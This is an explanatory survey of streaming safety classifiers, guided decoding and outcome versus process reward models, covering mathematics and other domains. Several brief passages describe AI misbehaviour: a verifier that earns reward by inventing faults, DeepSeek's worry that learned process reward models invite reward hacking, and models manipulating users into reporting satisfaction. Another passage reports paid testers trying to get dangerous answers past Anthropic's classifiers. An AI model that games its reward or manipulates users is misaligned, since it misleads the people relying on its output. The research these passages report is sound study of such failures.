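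*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on harder material. Its StreamSafe dataset includes the reasoning that some models write before they answer, where a model may discuss a dangerous request before declining it. The whole-response version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3 on the complete texts. If safe and unsafe responses are equally common, it wrongly flagged at most about 10 per cent of the safe ones. When the same model checked the text after every sentence, it flagged 45 per cent of the safe responses at least once. Repeated checks give a classifier more chances to make a mistake, but many of these false alarms must have come from text that looked harmful until the rest appeared.

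Training on partial responses helps here too. SentGuard, the classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on complete and partial responses, caught 90.5 per cent of harmful responses within two sentences, averaged over five test sets, and flagged 7.4 per cent of safe ones. On one of those sets, adding partial responses to the training data raised detection within two sentences from 61 to 89 per cent.

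In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe streaming guards that block the word "overdose" in advice on preventing overdoses. In their system, when the guard flags a token, a second model predicts the rest of the response and reasons about the whole. The system stops the response only if both models classify it as unsafe. This cut false refusals from 28.7 to 7.2 per cent on four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the success rate of attacks rose from 12.0 to 12.5 per cent.

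Some of that gain would come from adding any second model, because requiring two models to agree reduces false alarms. The guard's ability also matters. The small streaming version of Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 28.4 per cent of these responses, its whole-response counterpart 17.1 per cent, and a larger streaming version only 11.4 per cent.

A scorer can therefore usefully estimate from unfinished text whether the whole response will be harmful. Much of the extra error seems to occur on responses whose later text changes the meaning of the earlier text. The evidence for this is indirect because the false-alarm rates cover both refuted claims and other sensitive but harmless text.

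### Early detection and false alarms

The Qwen team measured the streaming classifier's delay by having people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86 per cent of the responses. Responses that included reasoning were harder, and the classifier flagged about 67 per cent of them within 128 tokens.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses and counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. They also tried different ways of turning the 16 continuation scores into one training target. The last column shows false alarms on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones.

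| Classifier | On time (%) | Late (%) | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, highest of the 16 scores | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

Training on the highest score makes a prefix look dangerous if even one continuation goes wrong, which leads to earlier stops and more false alarms. Training on the average is the best compromise. But in 91 per cent of the responses the marked sentence was the first one, so the test shows little about harm that appears late.

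Researchers also disagree about whether an early stop is a success. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 responses and found that Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop before the first marked token. The researchers call these stops premature and attribute them to overreaction to keywords, but a forecasting classifier is meant to stop before the harm appears. Harmful responses can't settle the question, because a classifier that predicts harm and one that reacts to a keyword both stop early on them. Harmless responses with the same openings are a better test.

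Fang and colleagues' own classifier needs no token labels. It uses the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard and tracks internal features that are more active in unsafe examples. On three sets of responses, its average F1 was 84.3, compared with 77.7 for the original model given the complete text. All of that gain came from one dataset, where F1 rose from 63.2 to 88.8, and the new classifier was slightly worse on the other two. Still, the result suggests that a model trained only to judge complete responses already tracks risk as it processes the text.

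A low threshold can stop harmful answers early. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a classifier that checked harmful answers sentence by sentence and interrupted 95 per cent of them before they finished, typically 7 per cent of the way through. The researchers chose that threshold for early stopping, and a strict limit on false alarms would let more harmful answers through. The same classifier can refer uncertain cases to another judge. When the half with the least certain scores was set aside, the classifier's error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent.

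### Judging the response with the request

Anthropic's original safeguard used one classifier for requests and another that read only the response. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that reads the response together with the request, since some responses are hard to interpret alone. They then reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the probe does the screening. Paid testers tried to defeat each system. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

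| System | Computation (original = 100) | Serious failures per million test queries | Real requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The classifier that read both sides of the exchange had half the failure rate of the one that read only responses, with fewer refusals. But the evidence on failures is thin, because the rates are based on 13 failures in 695,000 queries and 2 in 226,000. At the original rate, testers would have found about four failures in the second set, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The new classifier was also a larger model, so the added context may not explain all of the improvement. The final system's rate is based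 on a single failure.

*FreoStream* also compares results from the request alone with results from the request and the complete response. For the small whole-response Qwen3Guard, adding the response cut false refusals from 26.2 to 17.1 per cent and successful attacks from 55.7 to 30.3 per cent.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the original safeguard, reports that adding synthetic examples on harmless topics improved the safeguard's resistance to attacks by over 40 per cent. The researchers set the threshold by the refusal rate on harmless requests, so a classifier that recognizes those requests better can use a stricter threshold without refusing more of them.

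Streaming checks now need much less computation. The original safeguard added about 23 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1 per cent for the new one. Checks can also run on a separate model while the chatbot writes. SentGuard checks each sentence while the chatbot writes the next, and shows only sentences that have passed. In a simulation with responses of about 160 tokens, this added 36 milliseconds in total at ordinary writing speeds, compared with 576 if the chatbot paused for every check.

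### Steering the next token

A streaming classifier can only stop a response or let it continue. Guided decoding changes the probability of each next token without retraining the model that writes the text. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small "doctor" model to guide a large "patient" model.

Their method starts with ordinary comparisons between whole responses. The patient reads each response under two different instructions, one asking for helpful, accurate and polite answers and the other for less helpful answers that omit critical information. The method measures how much the instruction changes the log-probability of each token:

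$$\Delta_t = \left|\log \pi^{\text{pos}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi^{\text{neg}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right|$$

It divides $\Delta_t$ by the response's average and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Tokens that score below a cut-off get no reward. The rest get a positive reward if people preferred the response and a negative one if they rejected it.

Suppose "Never" has a probability of 0.6 under the helpful instruction and 0.1 under the other, while "do" has 0.9 under both. "Never" then gets a large reward and "do" gets none. Whether a reward is positive or negative depends only on the verdict on the whole response, because the formula ignores which instruction made the token more likely. As a result, a bad sentence in a preferred response can get positive rewards.

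The doctor then learns to turn these rewards into probabilities. Each prefix $s$ has a quantity called flow, $F(s) = Q(s)V(s)$, where $Q$ comes from the token rewards so far and $V$ is a learned estimate of the prefix's value. For any stretch of text from prefix $s_m$ to a longer prefix $s_n$, training pushes the doctor towards

$$\sum_{k=m}^{n-1} \log \pi_{\text{doctor}}(y_{k+1} \mid s_k) = \log \frac{F(s_n)}{F(s_m)}$$

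If a prefix has a flow of 10 and the same prefix followed by "No" has a flow of 8, the doctor model should give "No" a probability of 0.8. A 100-token response contains 5,050 contiguous stretches of tokens, so one comparison provides many training signals. A second loss trains $V$ to be higher after a token with a higher reward than after one with a lower reward.

During writing, the method combines the two models' probabilities:

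$$\pi(y_{t+1} \mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\text{patient}}(y_{t+1} \mid s_t)^{\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{doctor}}(y_{t+1} \mid s_t)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the patient gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, and the doctor gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so "No" has a final probability of 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Developers can also train separate doctors for helpfulness and harmlessness and change their weights at any time. In the paper's tests, using separate doctors gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than the competing methods.

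### Guided decoding against choosing among whole responses

Shen and colleagues compared several ways of guiding a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows each method's win rate against a model trained with DPO, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Method | Source of the guidance | Score against DPO (%) |
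|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Whole-response reward model applied to prefixes | 26.2 |
| Transfer-Q | Estimated final score after each candidate token | 33.4 |
| GenARM | Token scores trained on whole-response preferences | 52.3 |
| LLMdoctor | Token rewards and learned flow | 61.0 |

ARGS may have come last because it uses its reward model to score unfinished text, which the model was not trained to do. Transfer-Q (Chakraborty et al., 2024) estimates the value of each candidate token by having an already aligned model continue the response from that token and a reward model score the completed text. The reward model then scores the kind of text it was trained on, but generating so many continuations takes a lot of computation.

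Naive rejection sampling is the closest comparison with best-of-N, since it also writes complete responses and uses a reward model to decide which to keep. LLMdoctor won 76.6 per cent of comparisons against rejection sampling and lost 12.0 per cent, while it won 74.1 per cent against Transfer-Q and lost 21.4 per cent. Transfer-Q did somewhat better than rejection sampling against LLMdoctor, which is weak evidence that guiding generation by value beats choosing among finished responses. The ranking could change if rejection sampling drew more responses, and GPT-4o's overall preferences don't separate helpfulness from harmlessness.

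A guide also has to score the insulin claim before the model has written the refutation. If the guide makes the words "Cinnamon can replace insulin" less likely, it also suppresses good answers that quote the claim to reject it. But once the model has written the claim, the guide can lower the risk by making a refutation more likely, while a streaming classifier could only predict that risk. Best-of-N avoids the problem because the reward model scores the whole response, including the refutation.

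## Outcome and process reward models in mathematics

The insulin claim is hard to score early because the next sentence can reverse its meaning. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a valid deduction stays valid whatever the model writes next. Final answers are also easy to check. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, every answer is a whole number, so a program can compare it with the stored one. A person who knows the subject can also read a solution and mark the line where it goes wrong. Because the same text can have both an easy-to-obtain outcome label and meaningful step labels, mathematics became the main test bed for comparing outcome reward models (ORMs) with process reward models (PRMs).

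### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

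A second method replaces the annotators with a language model, which continues the solution several times from each step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a step's label as the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations from step 3 succeed, its label is 0.75.

Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, but a binary search can find the first error with fewer continuations. In a wrong solution of 16 steps, four tests are enough. The search first tests step 8. If some continuations from there succeed, the error is probably later, so the search tests step 12 next. If none succeed, it tests step 4.

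These labels measure how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. A faulty step may get a good label because a strong model later corrects the mistake, and a sound step may get a bad label because a weak model fails to finish the solution.

The third source is a language model that reads the solution and judges each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares all three. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, the PRM trained on human labels did best despite having the least data. The PRM trained on a judging model's labels came second, and the one trained on continuations came last, although it had the most data.

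Many developers now combine sources of labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one system in which people label only the steps where the automatic signals are uncertain, and another that gets its labels from formal verification software.

### From step scores to one score

Choosing between two solutions requires a single number for each. The table shows four ways to combine step scores into that number, using invented scores for two four-step solutions.

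| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Solution B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The minimum and the product favour B, while the average and the last step favour A. Solution A probably contains an error at step 3, but the high scores of its other three steps keep its average high. The product is also flawed, because it falls with every added step. If B had a fifth step that also scored 0.80, its product would drop to 0.33, below A's.

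The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM to predict whether all the steps so far are correct, so its last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty several times. When labels come from continuations, the last step's label is whether the final answer is right, because there is nothing left to continue, so using only that step's score turns the PRM into an ORM.

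The choice of how to combine step scores can matter less in practice than in the table. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tried the product and the minimum of the step scores, each with two ways of treating ambiguous steps. All four versions solved between 77.4 and 78.2 per cent of the test problems.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two main ways. The process version learned to imitate the written-out solutions in the dataset. The outcome version generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle.

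At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers selected one either by majority vote, which takes the most common answer, or with the help of a reward model. They then counted wrong final answers and had annotators look for faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer (%) | Right answer with faulty reasoning (%) |
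|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The last column gives the share of solutions with right answers that were faulty. The two kinds of training led to nearly equal accuracy on final answers, although outcome training needed only one to four tokens of human-provided text per question and process training needed hundreds. They differed clearly on reasoning. In one solution, an outcome-trained model calculated that a man uses six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by two to get the right answer for two days.

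The reasoning figures are noisy. The 19.8 per cent would fall to 7.9 per cent if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 31.7 per cent if one annotator were enough. For written solutions, the range is 4.8 to 18.0 per cent.

The last two rows of the table are also closer than one might expect, given that one reward model learned from step labels and the other from final answers. This is partly because the researchers had few step labels and started the PRM from the trained ORM. But the ORM had also learned something about steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. That would also explain why training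 the outcome version against the ORM's scores, instead of the final answers, cut its faulty reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

They advise using outcome feedback when "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available" and process feedback otherwise. If a program or a quick look can confirm the answer, the answer may be all that matters. A pupil learning the method, or a reader who can't trust an answer without its sources, also needs the steps to be right.

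### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and a much harder set of problems, MATH. Their labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning valid but misleading or unhelpful. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, because these best reveal the PRM's mistakes. They estimate that selecting solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

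They judged the reward models by best-of-N selection, in which the model writes many solutions and the reward model picks one. On 500 MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each, the PRM picked a right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM clearly beat both. Its lead also grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The same reward models, choosing among 100 solutions, gave these results on recent science and mathematics exams:

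| Exam | Problems | Majority vote (%) | ORM (%) | PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of supervision. The ORM's training set had about ten times as many solutions, and the PRM's solutions were selected to be difficult. Some of the ORM's labels were also wrong, because a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct.

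A smaller experiment removed both problems. The researchers used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label. The table shows each kind of label for three typical solutions.

| Solution | Step labels | Whole-solution label from the large PRM | Label from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, right answer | every step correct | correct | correct |
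| Error at step 3, wrong answer | correct, correct, incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Error at step 3, right answer | correct, correct, incorrect | incorrect | correct |

Reward models trained on final-answer labels did worst, those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM did better, and those trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels accept a solution only if the large PRM accepts every step, so they improve on final-answer labels by rejecting right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Step labels improve on whole-solution labels only by showing where the first mistake is, since both kinds agree on which solutions contain one.

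Lightman and colleagues explain that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more attempt failed provides little information. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues found no such gap in final answers because a few step labels give similar results to many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears with more of them.

The experiment shows that reward models are better at selecting solutions when they are trained to locate errors. It didn't test whether step rewards produce a better policy, because the researchers didn't use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. All the labels in the controlled comparison also came from a model that had learned from step labels.

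### The return to final answers

Both studies are now dated. The best model in the first got 12.7 per cent of school word problems wrong, whereas by late 2025 leading models were scoring close to full marks in competitions that grade only the final answer. This improvement came mostly from training with outcome rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case of training with outcome rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

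DeepSeek gives three reasons for not relying on process reward models (PRMs). First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but thought their benefit during training was too small to justify the extra computation.

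DeepSeek describes its experience but gives no figures for the failed attempts. It avoided both kinds of learned reward model for reasoning and used rules instead, such as comparing answers or running code, so the result doesn't show that ORMs are better than PRMs. Using rules fits the advice of Uesato and colleagues, because a program that checks the answer is a reliable measure, and also a complete one for a competition that grades only answers.

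Step rewards are still used in training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 33.1 per cent to 53.8 with outcome rewards and to 63.7 with process rewards. Small models rarely reach the right answer at first, so they may benefit more from partial credit. A mixed reward, with nine parts outcome to one part process, reached only 49.3 per cent, worse than outcome rewards alone. This is harder to explain, so the exact figures may depend a good deal on tuning or chance.

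*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the final answer priority over the process scores. A PRM may give high scores to fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer, so the method subtracts from each process score the average for solutions with the same outcome. If three wrong solutions have process scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, this leaves +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The adjusted scores still rank the wrong solutions against each other, but they don't reward wrong solutions as a group. The method consistently improved accuracy across several mathematics benchmarks.

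### How the systems of 2026 check mathematical work

Final-answer rewards did not solve the problem of faulty reasoning. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) estimated that 7.0 per cent of the solutions in a widely used collection of model-written solutions contained errors, even though the collection had been filtered by final answer. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6 per cent) had very poor reasoning scores. A proof problem may also have no final answer to check.

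*OPV* also addresses DeepSeek's first objection, that steps are hard to define. A reasoning model's output includes abandoned ideas and recalculations, so a wrong line halfway through may not affect the solution. In *OPV*, a language model first condenses the reasoning into the steps that the answer depends on. A verifier trained with labels from experts then looks for the first wrong step in this summary. Using the verifier to help choose among solutions raised one 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 55.2 to 73.3 per cent.

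In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and then scores the proof as a whole: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing faults. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The second model's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

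The verifier's score then served as a reward for writing proofs. This reward applied to the whole proof but depended on finding particular faults. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the faults it found to write better versions, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

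AI systems for research mathematics in 2026 often include a verification step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, which pairs a model that writes proofs with one that checks them. In a larger system, Danus, a group of agents builds on a shared network of verified facts.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compares reading a proof as a whole with checking every step. The step-by-step system rewrites each deduction in more detail, states which earlier results and outside theorems it uses, and accepts the proof only if every step passes. On 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, the whole-proof reader caught 8 of the 10 flawed ones, and the step-by-step system caught all 10. However, the step-by-step system failed to verify three of the valid proofs. In one case, it did not assume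 that a certain group is linear, which experts in the field take for granted. The sample is tiny, but catching more flawed proofs while failing to verify some valid ones is what one would expect when a single doubtful step is enough to reject a proof.

The strictest version of that rule is a formal proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every deduction. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 passed such a check, Quanta Magazine reported. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Outcome and process feedback are almost the same for a formal proof, because the software accepts the proof only if it accepts every step.

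Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what the Lean community had to establish: that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean, and that the formal statement means the same as the hypothesis mathematicians care about. Checking individual deductions can't settle the last question, which concerns the proof as a whole. The same difficulty arises when software translates ordinary proofs into Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) reports that its system did so faithfully for about 57 to 62 per cent of the problems on one benchmark in theoretical computer science.

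### Why one bad step sinks a proof but not an answer

A proof fails if any step fails, so a developer knows how to combine step scores, and annotators can stop at the first mistake, as they did in both early studies. Helpfulness has no such rule. An answer about ibuprofen can be good despite a clumsy sentence, and an answer whose sentences are all true can be useless because it omits the warning about ulcers. Using the lowest sentence score would give the first answer the score of its clumsy sentence and the second full marks. Averaging the scores would also miss the omitted warning, and would let several good sentences outweigh a dangerous one.

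Scoring harmlessness is sometimes closer to checking a proof, since one leaked phone number spoils a response however good the rest is. But a response can also quote a false claim about insulin and refute it, much as a proof can assume a statement in order to derive a contradiction. A proof normally announces the assumption first, though, so a checker reading from the top knows how to treat it.

A proof can be correct without helping its reader. The checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show that it is correct but do not explain it, and Alpöge did not release a version for people to read because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

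Uesato and colleagues also noted that rewarding answers in mathematics tends to improve the steps, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. But in other domains, bad behaviour can raise the outcome score, as when a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Lightman and colleagues said they didn't know how far their own result would extend beyond mathematics. A later comparison across 14 domains tests this directly.

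For general conversation, DeepSeek trained R1 with learned reward models instead of the reward it used for mathematics. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, which the user would rely on, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model scored the entire response, including the reasoning, because harmful content could appear anywhere in it.

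## Outcome and process reward models outside mathematics

Like mathematics problems, legal and medical questions can have right answers, but fewer people can check each step of the reasoning, and their time is expensive.

Two early papers suggested that step labels from mathematics don't carry over well to other subjects. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained process reward models with step labels for mathematics only. When used to choose the best of 64 responses, these models consistently beat outcome models on MATH problems. The smaller process model also beat its outcome counterpart at programming but did worse at graduate-level science, while the larger one did worse at programming and better at science. *VersaPRM*, a process reward model trained on synthetic reasoning from many subjects, improved on majority voting in law by 7.9 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for a mathematics model.

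A fair test therefore needs step labels from every subject. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test across 14 domains, using the *VersaPRM* data, in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*.

### Four ways to check a solution

The paper compares four verifiers, which are reward models used to pick the best of several finished solutions. All four start from the same base models. Two are classifiers, which output only a probability, and two write out their checks before giving a verdict.

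| Verifier | Labels it learns from | How it scores a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome classifier | One per solution | One probability that the solution is correct |
| Process classifier | One per step, up to the first error | The lowest of its step probabilities |
| Written outcome judge | One per solution | Writes a check of the whole, then "Yes" or "No" |
| Written process judge | One per step, up to the first error | Writes a verdict on each step until it finds an error, then "Yes" or "No" |

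The judges that write out their checks assess each solution 10 or 16 times, and the solution's score is the average probability of "Yes". Lee and colleagues trained these judges on example checks written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, keeping only the checks whose verdicts matched the labels.

In mathematics, the results matched earlier work. After training on the human step labels in PRM800K, the process classifier beat the outcome classifier at choosing among 16 solutions. With the smallest base model, the outcome classifier did worse than a majority vote. The outcome classifier's training labels counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, so the process classifier's advantage came from labels that showed where the errors were. The written judges did better than both classifiers, and the outcome judge did slightly better than the process judge.

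### Results in 14 domains

The main test used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, in subjects from law and history to engineering. The training data held about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with steps labelled by the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Five models then wrote solutions to 2,063 test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each verifier chose among 16 solutions.

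| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Process classifier | Written process judge | Written outcome judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
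| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 69.2 |

The process classifier's advantage disappeared, and the written outcome judge was best in every row. Lee and colleagues call the written process judge uncompetitive, which is a little harsh because it matches the classifiers on average in this table. With only four solutions to choose from, though, the written process judge averaged 60.9 per cent, behind the outcome classifier (62.5) and the process classifier (62.1).

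The researchers also tested the same verifiers on new sets of questions. The written outcome judge did best on graduate-level science. In medicine and law, both written judges clearly beat both classifiers. The outcome judge beat the process judge on one model's solutions and roughly tied with it on another's.

The classifiers also needed more data. When the researchers trained each verifier on a single subject, the classifiers became much less accurate, while the judges that write out their reasoning lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. Writing out the reasoning apparently lets a judge use more of what its base model had already learned about law or medicine.

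### Solutions that recover from an error

One possible cause is that process models can't give credit for a correction. Suppose a solver first attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle, then notices the abnormal heart tracing and correctly diagnoses a heart attack. The first step deserves a low score, and if the lowest step score becomes the total, the correct diagnosis can't raise that total.

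The training data reinforce this. Under the labelling instructions, a good step can correct an earlier mistake, but the labelling model must report only the first bad step. Training ignores everything after that step, so a process model is never trained on a correction labelled as good.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect in mathematics, where human step labels were available. In ProcessBench, 15.3 per cent of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Both process verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions. With a larger base model, the outcome verifiers judged them better and the process verifiers judged them worse, perhaps because a larger model learns more thoroughly the rule that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

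An outcome verifier could also succeed by recognizing the right answer and ignoring the reasoning. To test this, the researchers kept each final step but replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome verifiers became much less accurate, so they must have been using the earlier steps.

However, the 15.3 per cent includes solutions in which two errors cancel out, as well as genuine recoveries. These solutions also have a wrong step and a right answer, so a verifier gets credit on the test for accepting them. That suits someone who needs only the answer, but Uesato and colleagues also cared about the reasoning and counted such solutions as failures.

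### How step errors compound

Process verifiers also have more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct step 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It accepts a flawless five-step solution with probability $0.98^5$, or about 0.90, and a flawless 50-step solution with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct if all earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the verifier's estimate. The probability that the whole solution is correct is the product of the $u_t$, so its logarithm is a sum, and the error in the logarithm is a sum too:

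$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\big)$$

Errors on nearby steps may partly cancel. Suppose the random part of each step's error has an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance between closer ones is never below $-\rho$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

If the errors are independent and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the typical error in the logarithm of the estimated probability is at least 0.22 for a five-step solution and 0.71 for a 50-step one. The estimated probability is then typically off by a factor of 1.25 for the short solution and 2 for the long one.

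For outcome verifiers, the paper proves that the error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length. But the proof assumes that the variance of their error doesn't grow with length, which is much of what a reader would want shown. That may not hold for a judge that reads 50 steps at once, since it could lose track of the argument. The proof also assumes that a correct final answer implies correct steps throughout, so it doesn't cover solutions that recover from a wrong step. It multiplies step scores, whereas the experiments use the lowest score, although the two rules gave similar results.

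The measurements support the claim about process verifiers more directly. On MMLU-Pro, both process verifiers lost more accuracy than the outcome verifiers as solutions grew longer. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and a verifier's improvement over a majority vote was −0.058 for the process classifier and −0.608 for the written process judge, against 0.316 for the outcome classifier and 0.399 for the written outcome judge. With only 14 subjects, chance is an unlikely explanation only if a correlation exceeds about 0.53 in either direction, and the written process judge's is the only one that does.

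### Noisy labels and missing examples

Step labels from a language model are less reliable than those from people. In the multi-domain data they are also biased, because the instructions tell the labelling model to mark a step as bad if checking it would take a lot of effort. A sound step that relies on an obscure legal precedent can therefore get the same label as a false one.

To see how much bad labels matter, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The process classifier's accuracy fell sharply. The written process judge's accuracy fell much less, so they looked for another reason why the judge did poorly outside mathematics.

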